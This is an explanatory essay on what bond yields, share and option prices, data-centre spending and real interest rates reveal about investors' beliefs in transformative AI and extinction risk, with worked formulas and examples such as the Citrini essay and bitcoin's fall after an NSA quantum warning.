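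AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a payment of 10% to 14%, a multiple of five to seven on the usual definition. That payment may be too low to attract investors. Beazley already pays 10.5% on notes with about the same expected loss, and it has an established modelling firm and a series of earlier bonds to reassure investors, while the 2% for AI is a guess.

Without a credible model, an AI bond would be less informative than other catastrophe bonds. If one sold with a spread of 12%, investors would be expecting to lose 5.5% a year at the terrorism bond's multiple, or 1.4% at the multiple on Beazley's safest notes. That range would rule out some extreme beliefs about the chance of a large AI accident, but most of the disagreement would fall within it.

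AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators assume. But investors could also stay away because the trigger was badly written or because they already had too much money in AI shares, so a failed sale would be about as hard to interpret as an insurer's refusal.

No trigger could make the bond a bet on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Similarly, extinction hardly affects an insurer because nobody would be left to sue, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

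An AI bond would be more useful for comparing developers. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger and maturity, investors would face much the same uncertainty about AI and the same link to the stock market in both. Most of the risk premium would then cancel out when the yields were compared, and a persistent difference would suggest that investors thought one developer was more likely to cause a disaster. The proposed safety surcharge complicates this because the index would set part of each developer's payment. An analyst would have to compare the bonds' trading prices. If investors paid less for one developer's bond even after the surcharge, they probably thought that the index understated that developer's risk.

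## What do share and option prices say about AI?

A lender gets back at most what it is owed, so credit spreads mainly reflect what could go wrong. Shareholders keep whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, which could be an enormous amount if AI works as well as its developers hope. Share prices should therefore reflect both good and bad AI outcomes, which makes them harder to interpret than credit spreads.

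### Why a share price is ambiguous

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $2 a share next year. Investors require a yearly return *r*, expect the dividend to grow at a rate *g*, and see a chance *h* each year that payments stop for good, perhaps because nobody is left to receive them. The share is then worth roughly

price = $2 / (*r* + *h* − *g*)

| What investors expect | *g* | *r* | *h* | Price |
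|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 5% | 7% | 0% | $100 |
| Faster growth | 6% | 7% | 0% | $200 |
| Faster growth and a higher required return | 6% | 8% | 0% | $100 |
| Faster growth and a yearly risk of extinction | 6% | 7% | 1% | $100 |
| Faster growth, but new companies earn the extra profits | 5% | 7% | 0% | $100 |

One extra percentage point of growth doubles the price, and any of three other changes can cancel it out. The required return could easily rise along with growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin likewise says that faster growth might or might not push share prices up, while extinction risk pushes them down. Even when an AI model's release clearly moves share prices, investors may be reacting to cost. According to *The Reaction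 of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), they were reacting partly to how cheaply DeepSeek said it had trained its model.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk into four themes: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. It then tests whether shares that are more exposed to a theme earn different returns. Results differed by theme, and at least one seemed to affect returns. None of the themes covers losing control of AI, so the study can't show whether investors worry about that. The misinformation theme also turned out to be largely about regulation.

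### What data-centre spending implies about growth

Companies' own spending is another form of revealed preference. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask how productive AI would have to be to justify what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are spending on it:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
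| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

In their model, a company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar only just earns its required return. If productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor *X*, the companies want *X* times as much equipment. They had about $620 billion of it before the boom, assuming that a quarter wears out each year and that the $155 billion they spent in 2022 just replaced this. From 2024 to 2027 they would have to expand the stock to *X* times its old size, and also replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year and a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three. Altogether that costs

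$620 billion × (1.75*X* − 0.75)

The five companies' spending over those years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives an *X* of about 2.7.

A 2.7-fold jump adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector produced around 3% of output to begin with. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
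|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump happens, so the larger figures mostly follow from an assumption. Even 5% is far more than the best-known sceptical estimate. That estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, was that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

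The factor of 2.7 is also uncertain. None of the companies has given formal guidance for 2027, and if they spent only as much as in 2026, it would be 2.4. For individual companies, it ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. More importantly, the method shows what executives would have to believe for their spending to make sense, and they can be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Each company may also be spending as if it will win most of the market, which they can't all do.

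Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of an AI jump in the years after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were 1.06% of the index's price. The paper assumes that investors require a real return of about 8%, which is the 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS plus 5% for the risk of owning shares. The formula above then implies that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. If all of that growth comes from AI jumps of the same size as before, the chance of a jump is about 4% a year.

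This 4% is much less reliable than the 2.7. If investors require only 3% extra for owning shares, the implied chance falls to 2.7%, and if dividends would also have grown by 2% a year without AI, it falls to 1.6%. The dividend figure also leaves out the cash companies return by buying back their own shares. Another part of the paper, where required returns adjust to expected growth, raises a more basic problem. A claim on everything people consume then costs 49.5 times current consumption whether a boom is likely or impossible, because the higher required return exactly cancels the higher growth. In that version, the chance of a boom could not be inferred from the overall level of share prices.

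Spending on data centres is also very weak evidence of what companies believe about extinction. The equipment wears out so quickly that companies need to earn about 40 cents a year on each dollar they spend on it. By the paper's figures, a 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise that to about 41 cents and reduce the amount of equipment they want by only about 4%. An executive who was quite worried about extinction could therefore build almost as many data centres as one who wasn't.

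### When a high price expresses fear

High prices for AI shares look like optimism. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that some of the demand could come from people who are afraid of losing their livelihoods to AI. If AI destroys the value of their work, AI shares should soar at the same time, so owning some is a kind of insurance. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from an outline. Chen warns that one of its later propositions is wrong as stated, but the pricing formula is simple enough to check by hand.)

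In the model, a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. The rest goes to owners of private stakes in AI companies, and the household can't buy these stakes. Dividends from listed AI companies rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs.

To see why this matters for prices, suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity and two shares that each pay $100 next year if nothing unusual happens. The first row below uses Chen's figures, including a level of risk aversion that makes a dollar worth 3.16 times as much after a 25% fall in consumption. The other rows change only what happens to the household.

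| Household's consumption in a singularity | Value of a dollar then | Value of next year's payment from the AI share | From the other share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 3.16 | $109.10 | $102.80 |
| Stays the same | 1 | $102.20 | $100.20 |
| Rises by 50% | 0.20 | $99.60 | $99.20 |

The table ignores interest. In the bottom row, everyone shares in the boom, and the AI share's payment is worth slightly less than $100 even though it might more than triple. Investors would be so rich by then that they'd hardly care about the extra money. They pay more now in the top row because they'd need the money badly.

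Over many years the effect builds up:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of $1 of AI dividends | Price of $1 of other dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. If a fifth of singularities also caused extinction, AI shares would cost only 1.7 times as much, because they are no use as a hedge if their owners die. The price of AI shares therefore rises with fear of a singularity but falls with fear of extinction.

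It's hard to tell how much of this happens in real markets. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but also that some of the gap reflects faster earnings growth rather than fear. Wealthy people own most shares, and they depend less on wages than the household in the model. The premium should shrink if ordinary investors can buy into companies that are now private, which is one possible way to test the idea. Anthropic's planned share sale would be a small step in that direction, although many other things would affect prices at the same time.

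### Reading probabilities from options

A share has a single price, but dozens of options on it may trade at once, each paying out over a different range of outcomes. A call option gives its owner the right to buy the share at a fixed price, the strike. A call with a $200 strike pays $30 if the share ends at $230 and nothing if it ends below $200. Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 how to calculate the whole risk-neutral distribution of the future share price from the prices of calls at every strike.

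Three strikes are enough to see how. Suppose a share costs $100 today and one-year calls on it have these invented prices, again ignoring interest:

| Strike | Price of the call |
|---|---|
| $190 | $2.00 |
| $200 | $1.60 |
| $210 | $1.30 |

Someone who buys the $190 call and sells the $200 call pays 40 cents and receives $10 if the share ends above $200. The payout is smaller if the share ends between $190 and $200, and zero if it ends below $190. The risk-neutral chance of ending above about $195 is therefore 0.40/10, or 4%. The same calculation with the $200 and $210 calls gives a 3% chance of ending above about $205. The difference, 1%, is the chance of ending between $195 and $205. In general, the probability density at a strike is the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike (adjusted for interest).

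Put options, which give the right to sell at the strike price, can be used in the same way to estimate the chance of a crash. If a $50 put costs 60 cents and a $40 put costs 30 cents, the risk-neutral chance of the share price ending below about $45 is 3%.

Risk-neutral probabilities need correcting to show what investors believe. Investors probably think the crash is less likely than its risk-neutral probability, but for the boom we don't know whether to correct up or down. The 3% chance of ending above $205 becomes 6% if the boom would make investors rich and they would then value a dollar half as much, but about 1% if they would lose their jobs, as in Chen's model.

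Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of the chance of transformative AI based on option prices. *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, a forum post from January 2025, argues that calls that would pay out after a huge rise in the American stock market were too cheap, given the progress in AI. The S&P 500 was then near 6,100. According to the post, the price of a call roughly halved with each extra 1,000 points on the strike, for strikes between 10,000 and 12,000.

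If the 11,000 call costs half as much as the 10,000 call, then in the outcomes where the index ends above 10,000, its risk-neutral average is at most 12,000. So option traders allowed for a very good few years but put little weight on the market doubling twice. They may have thought an explosive boom more likely than this suggests if they expected to value money much less in one. The average could also include a tiny chance of something far more extreme.

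The method gives little information about outcomes above the highest strike. A 1% chance of ending 1,000 points above it and a 0.1% chance of ending 10,000 points above it add the same amount to the price of the call at that strike. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) analyses this problem for crashes, where a limited set of option prices doesn't determine the tail of the distribution. It also cites Martin and Shi's finding that risk-neutral probabilities overstate the chance of a crash most severely during crises, when people are most likely to quote them.

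Few people trade options with such distant strikes, so the quoted prices can easily be off by a few cents. In the example above, if the true price of the $200 call were $1.65 instead of $1.60, the implied chance of ending near $200 would fall from 1% to zero.

Options also expire too soon for most questions about AI. In January 2025, the longest-dated options on the S&P 500 ran until December 2030, and those on single companies usually ended in December 2027. Even the S&P 500 options would expire only a month after the date when Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system.

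It's easier to infer an event's probability from option prices when everyone knows its date. *Options markets as political forecasts* estimates Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2024 election from S&P 500 options, by treating their prices as a mixture of what the market would do if he won and if he lost. An analyst could try the same with "transformative AI" and "no transformative AI", but would have to guess both the date and how shares would react.

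In May 2026, according to Saxo (2026), protection against a large fall in the S&P 500 cost considerably more than a bet on an equally large rise, which is normal for the whole market. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) finds the opposite for the giant companies at the centre of the AI boom, whose options were priced more for large gains. Its model used option prices to predict which shares would crash. In that AI-led market, it rated a share that later crashed as more likely to crash than one that didn't about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore had a modest ability to predict ordinary crashes, whatever their cause.

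### A fictional memo and a 1% fall

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace white-collar workers, who stop spending and default on their mortgages, until unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38% (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026). Citrini described the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction" (OODA Loop, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1%, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

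If the essay caused the whole fall and investors thought its scenario would cost them 38%, a 1% fall means they raised its probability by about 2.6 percentage points (1/38). That is an upper limit, because there was plenty of other news. President Trump had announced on Saturday that a new global tariff would be 15% instead of 10% (Choe, 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*). Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws in software, and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike fell by 9.8%. IBM fell by 13% on news that Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language, according to *Stock Market Update*.

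The timing doesn't show how much the tariffs and the essay each moved the market. Sosnick (2026), of the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened flat and briefly rose before AI fears took hold, but investors already knew about both before the market opened.

It's more informative to look at which shares fell. American Express lost 7.2% and Capital One 8.8%, which *Stock Market Update* attributes to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners. That explanation is close to the essay's argument and has little to do with tariffs. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of share prices in the days around 24 February, also found that investors distinguished between business models rather than selling everything connected with AI.

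The belief that changed was probably about which companies AI would hurt. Investors had been selling the likely losers for weeks, and Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports a larger fall of 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the essay came out. Many economists doubted the essay's logic. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that companies would reinvest the profits from AI or pay them to people who would spend them. Halperin doubted the essay for the same reason, but saw the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look when they price shares.

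The essay made an argument but contained very little new data. If prices already reflected all available information, the essay should not have moved them unless its argument was new to investors. Some investors may have sold without believing the argument, because they expected others to sell.

### Bitcoin and the weaknesses in cryptography

Bitcoin reacted much more sharply to AI news in December. Its owners control their coins with secret numbers called private keys, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of sensitive American networks to move faster to cryptography that quantum computers can't break, citing discoveries by AI companies. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell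 by about 13% the next day. By that Saturday it was below $41,000, about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

Much of that halving came before the warning. Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026) notes that Bitcoin had already dropped to about $55,500 in November. It also cites other reasons CoinDesk gave for Thursday's fall, including talk of higher interest rates and transfers of coins from some of the oldest wallets, whose owners might have been about to sell.

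Bitcoin lost about 25% over the week, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), another account based on CoinDesk. If a successful attack would make Bitcoin worthless, and nothing else moved the price, investors raised the chance of one by about 25 percentage points. If an attack would only halve the price, they raised it by about 50. Both figures seem too high, given that US agencies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Forced selling probably explains some of the fall. In one day, exchanges closed out $4.48 billion of bets on cryptocurrencies, mostly by people who had borrowed to bet on rising prices and had to sell regardless of what they believed.

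Even so, the fall is better evidence about AI than the Citrini episode, because it followed an official warning about something AI had done, and the warning concerned the technology Bitcoin depends on. Investors seem to have become more worried that someone would break Bitcoin's cryptography before its users replaced it. The bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million coins, roughly a tenth of the total, are in wallets whose public keys are already exposed. The bank also expects the response to be slow, because Bitcoin has no central authority that could order an upgrade. In Tangermann (2026), *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein describes the price as a "prediction market" on whether the upgrade will come before quantum computers do. An investor could doubt that it will and still think AI will stay under human control.

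On Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and Bitcoin rose almost 8%, from about $41,400 to $44,600. Investors had apparently feared something worse. The investor Martin Shkreli had spread a claim that OpenAI could now make ordinary computers as good as quantum computers at the relevant mathematics, which two senior OpenAI researchers denied. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public but didn't say which systems were affected.

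## Why might expected transformative AI raise interest rates?

Hope for AI can raise a share price while fear of extinction lowers it, so an observer can't separate the two from the price alone. Long-term real interest rates may be easier to interpret, because both beliefs should push them up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis), and then expanded it into an academic paper, whose latest version is from June 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite that version in their own work on interest rates, and describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI will affect rates.

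### Why hope and fear both discourage saving

Most people prefer a steady standard of living, so they move money from years when they have plenty to years when they don't, which economists call consumption smoothing. For example, a medical student borrows because she expects to earn a doctor's salary later, and a doctor close to retirement saves.

Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich within ten years has less reason to save, because saving would move money from a relatively poor year to a very rich one. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has no reason to save for anything after that. Both would like to spend more now, and perhaps borrow to do it.

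But people can't all spend more now, because the economy produces only so much in a year. If many people want to borrow and few want to lend, lenders can charge more, and the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to put off spending. In the March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, Halperin compared savings to apples, which cost more when there are fewer of them. Companies that borrow to build data centres should also push rates up. Halperin mentioned a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta and thought such borrowing was probably raising rates already.

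### What goes into a real interest rate

Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year at a real rate *r*. Lending means giving up whatever the dollar would buy today. In return the lender gets 1 + *r* dollars next year, but can enjoy them only if still alive, and will value them less if much richer by then. The interest rate settles where people are indifferent between lending the dollar and spending it. If growth follows a bell curve, this works out as

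*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*²

| Symbol | What it measures | Effect on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ* | Impatience, the preference for enjoying something now over a year from now | Raises it |
| *δ* | The yearly chance of human extinction | Raises it |
| *γ* | Aversion to uneven consumption, or how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | Makes growth and uncertainty matter more |
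| *g* | Expected yearly growth in consumption per person | Raises it |
| *σ* | Uncertainty, as the standard deviation of that growth | Lowers it |

Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the November 2023 draft of their paper, give an equivalent equation that counts extinction risk as part of impatience. They apply it to two kinds of transformative AI. "Aligned" AI does what people want and raises economic growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI causes human extinction. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, and ignoring uncertainty, the formula gives:

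| Expectation | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, with a risk of extinction | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

In the post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates had never exceeded 5% in their data, so 31% would be extraordinary. A 5% annual risk of extinction is also extreme, since it means a better than even chance that everyone is dead within 14 years, yet it raises the rate only as much as five extra percentage points of growth would. A real rate of 8% could therefore mean that investors feared extinction, or that they expected 7% growth and no risk of it.

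The growth effect depends heavily on *γ*. Chow and colleagues' draft cites a usual range equivalent to *γ* between 0.5 and 5. If growth rose from 2% to 30%, the real rate would rise by 14 percentage points at the bottom of that range and by 140 at the top. A 5% extinction risk adds five points whatever the value of *γ*.

Uncertainty counteracts both effects by lowering interest rates, because people save more in case the future is bad. This reduction is normally small. If growth typically varies by 2 percentage points from year to year and *γ* is 1, uncertainty lowers the rate by 0.02 points. If AI raised that variation to 20 points, uncertainty would lower the rate by 2 points, or by 8 points with *γ* at 2.

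A disaster that people survive can therefore have the opposite effect from extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI causes a collapse in which everyone's consumption falls by 30% next year, and that consumption otherwise grows by 2%. Savings would be very valuable after the collapse, so people save more now and the real interest rate falls from 3% to about 0.7%. With a 5% chance of extinction instead, the rate rises to 8%. Inferring fear of AI from interest rates therefore requires knowing which disaster people are afraid of.

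The interest rate on a longer loan depends on what people expect over its whole life. If everyone knew that 30% growth would start in exactly fifteen years, ten-year loans would still pay 3%, but twenty-year loans would pay 10% a year and thirty-year loans 17%. When the Mercatus interviewer asked whether the eventual heat death of the universe should already be raising interest rates, Halperin replied that it would, but only on loans that last that long. Comparing rates on loans of different lengths could therefore show whether and when investors expect transformative AI.

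### Why the authors prefer interest rates to shares

Share prices would be hard to interpret even if nobody feared extinction, because the same *γ* that makes growth raise interest rates also makes it raise the return that shareholders require. With *γ* at 2 and *ρ* at 1%, the required return is 5% if growth is 2%, and 9% if growth is 4%. A share that pays a $1 dividend next year is then worth $33 with slow growth and only $20 with fast growth. With *γ* at 1 the two effects cancel, and below 1 faster growth raises the price. (One sentence in the 2023 draft gives this condition the wrong way round, though the example that follows it is right.)

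There are also more practical problems. The company that develops transformative AI might be one whose shares the public can't buy, as Chow and colleagues noted of OpenAI in 2023, or a government might take over the company and share out the profits. Land and raw materials could become very valuable if AI can replace workers but can't make more land. However, they would be worth nothing after human extinction, and higher interest rates would reduce their value today. Chow and colleagues seem to have kept this view in the June 2026 version of the paper. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, that version concludes that AI could move interest rates a lot, while the equity premium, the extra return investors get for owning shares instead of safe bonds, might rise or fall.

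### Do real rates rise with expected growth?

This is hard to check because most government bonds pay a fixed number of dollars or pounds, so their real interest rate depends on how much inflation lenders expect. Many earlier studies estimated expected inflation by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have predicted that American inflation would stay at about 3.7% over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The estimated real rate would have been a percentage point too low.

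Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, such as TIPS, whose yields are already real interest rates. They took the yield at the end of each year and compared it with average economic growth over the life of the bond:

| Country | Bond data start in | Length of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1999 | 10, 15 and 20 years |
| United Kingdom | 1985 | 10, 15 and 20 years |
| Canada | 1991 | 10 years |
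| Australia | 1995 | 10 years |

Faster growth followed higher real interest rates for all three lengths of bond. For ten-year bonds, each extra percentage point in the real rate went with about one extra point of yearly growth, judging by forecasts from a line fitted to the data. At the end of 2022, the forecasts were 2.6% a year for the United States, where the real rate was 1.6%, and 0.7% for Britain, where it was −0.2%.

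The graphs provide much less evidence than their number of points suggests. Because the growth figures end in 2022, the American twenty-year bonds can be tested only with rates from 1999 to 2002, and those four twenty-year periods overlap almost entirely. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and mention that ageing populations and other slow changes affected interest rates during these years. They also make a much larger comparison of bond yields and growth, both without subtracting inflation, in 39 countries since 1954. It shows the same pattern, but inflation raises both numbers, and they consider it significantly weaker evidence.

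Chow and colleagues' better test was whether real interest rates rose when forecasters at the time became more optimistic about growth. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which regularly asks professional forecasters about inflation and growth over the next ten years and has data for 89 countries. Chow and colleagues subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary ten-year bond yields to get real rates for many countries that have no inflation-linked bonds. They also collected yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. For both sets, they used credit default swaps, where available, to remove the part of the yield that compensates lenders for the risk that a government won't repay.

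| Rise in the real rate when expected growth rises by one point | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Survey-based rates: consumption growth | Survey-based rates: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

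All twelve estimates are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. In the simplest version of the theory, each is also an estimate of *γ*. The average estimate for inflation-linked bonds is 0.56. At that value, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 16 percentage points instead of 28. That would still be far outside anything in the data.

Real interest rates do move with expected growth, but the link is weak. Changes in expected growth account for only 1% to 10% of the variation in how real rates changed. To limit noise, the paper's main estimates exclude cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though the paper reports that most of the results hold up with those cases included. The main estimates therefore come from small changes in expectations, and applying them to explosive growth assumes that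 the same relationship holds for a change more than fifty times as large.

Earlier studies mostly found a modest link between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, attribute the difference to those studies' use of shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both. Over a year or two, high rates can go with low growth, because people spend less and the economy slows when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation. Over ten years or more, prices and wages have time to adjust, and expected growth should matter more.

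Very long historical studies have a different problem. In one series, government bond yields rose sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect this was because lenders feared that governments wouldn't repay.

They have had more trouble showing that growth expectations cause the higher rates. The 2023 draft says that announcements of new patents, which might make people more optimistic about growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, raise both later growth and real rates. But it gives no figures for this and marks the section "In progress". The December 2024 abstract, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version's result as a positive correlation.

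### Do people save less when they expect to die?

The evidence on extinction is more indirect, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues rely instead on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy there, people saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment in Malawi, people who had been too pessimistic about their survival invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them how long they were likely to live. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

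These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but none of them shows an effect on interest rates. The families studied in Malawi, for example, are too few to affect global saving. Expecting extinction might also reduce saving more than expecting to die young, because parents who expect to die young may still save for their children, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit.

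Nuclear war would be a closer comparison, but the evidence is poor. The 2023 post mentions a few studies that found that, during the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war was more likely saved less. The draft that followed ten months later describes some of this research as finding the opposite. Most people would also expect a nuclear war to leave some survivors, which would give them a reason to save.

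### From AI timelines to interest rates

Chow and colleagues also worked in the other direction, calculating the interest rate implied by a published forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The forecast was by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation the human brain performs and projected when computers would match it. In 2020 Cotra put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at 10%, with a median date of 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040. Chow and colleagues concluded that real rates would be substantially higher if investors believed this forecast, and unrealistically high if they expected transformative AI much sooner.

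A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose an extra dollar is worth nothing once transformative AI has arrived, because everyone is either dead or too rich to care. A bond that pays out in 2050 is then valuable only if AI hasn't arrived by that year. If investors at the end of 2022 gave that a 50% chance, they would pay half as much for the bond as they would without AI. Halving the price of a bond with 28 years to run adds about 2.5 percentage points to its yearly return. In general,

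addition to the yearly rate = −ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives within the bond's life of *T* years.

| Belief at the end of 2022 | Chance of arrival | Years | Most it would add to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 forecast, before 2030 | 10% | 7 | 1.5 points |
| Cotra's 2020 forecast, by 2050 | 50% | 28 | 2.5 points |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast, by 2040 | 50% | 18 | 3.9 points |
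| Near-certainty within ten years | 90% | 10 | 23 points |

These figures are upper limits unless AI leaves lenders poorer. If AI raised growth to 30% only a year before the bond paid out, people would be only about 30% richer by then, and the dollar would keep about three-quarters of its value to them.

Actual rates were far below these levels when the post came out. The thirty-year American real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%, and Britain had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Adding 2.5 points to the formula's 3% for ordinary growth would put the thirty-year rate at about 5.5%. But even without AI, the formula predicts almost twice the rate lenders were getting, so the gap between 1.6% and 5.5% partly reflects a fault in the model and overstates how strongly investors disagreed with Cotra. The last row of the table avoids this problem,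 because a rise of 23 points would be visible after any plausible correction. This fits the post's most confident claim, that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines, of ten years or less.

### Which beliefs would show up in interest rates?

Halperin calls the method a "simple gut check" for very fast growth. If investors were confident that growth would reach 30% a year, or even 10%, real rates would be much higher, but Halperin thinks it would be hard to detect a belief that growth will rise from 2% or 3% to 5%. With *γ* at 1, a rise from 2% to 5% would add three points to real rates, and with the authors' estimate of 0.56 it would add 1.7. By Halperin's rough figures, long-term rates had risen by three to four points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and the central banks' response to it. A belief in 5% growth could easily account for part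 of that rise without anyone being able to tell.

That limit matters because 5% growth would be remarkable. The American economy grew by only about 4% a year at the height of the internet boom in the late 1990s. AI could therefore affect the economy more than the internet did without giving a clear signal in interest rates.

Moderate fears of extinction would be hard to detect in interest rates. Amodei's 25% chance within the next few decades would add about one percentage point to the thirty-year real rate, if we take "few" to mean three. The expert median is a 5% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Even if every such catastrophe were an extinction, this would add only about seven basis points to the rate on a loan lasting until 2100, and interest rates move by more than that in an ordinary week. Low rates are good evidence that investors as a group don't consider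 extinction likely in the near future, but they reveal little about whether investors put the chance at zero or at several per cent.

### A choice between two conclusions

The 2023 post argues that if financial markets are good at combining what people know, low real rates mean that transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, and people who expect it sooner should reconsider. Chow and colleagues called this the best available "outside view" on AI timelines, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on a detailed model of the technology, but they also described it as only one of several models that people should consider.

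Markets may instead be wrong, in which case people who know better can profit. They could bet that real rates will rise. An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses about a quarter of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point, and nearly two-thirds when it rises by 3.5 points, so betting against it before such a rise would make a lot of money. The paper estimated that if markets were wrong, the mistake was worth about $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. A philanthropist could also borrow cheaply now, spend the money on AI safety, and repay it later when everyone is richer. It is unclear whether investors could collect these profits, especially if they expect to die first.

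Investors might have missed something, since superforecasters and AI experts have both underestimated how fast AI would improve. People in Silicon Valley also back their short timelines with their money and careers. Halperin acknowledges that they are investing tens of billions of dollars on the belief that AI will soon bring another industrial revolution, but doesn't think that either they or the bond market must be about to be badly surprised. AI companies could make a lot of money over the next five or ten years in a boom like the internet's, and explosive growth could still come twenty years later.

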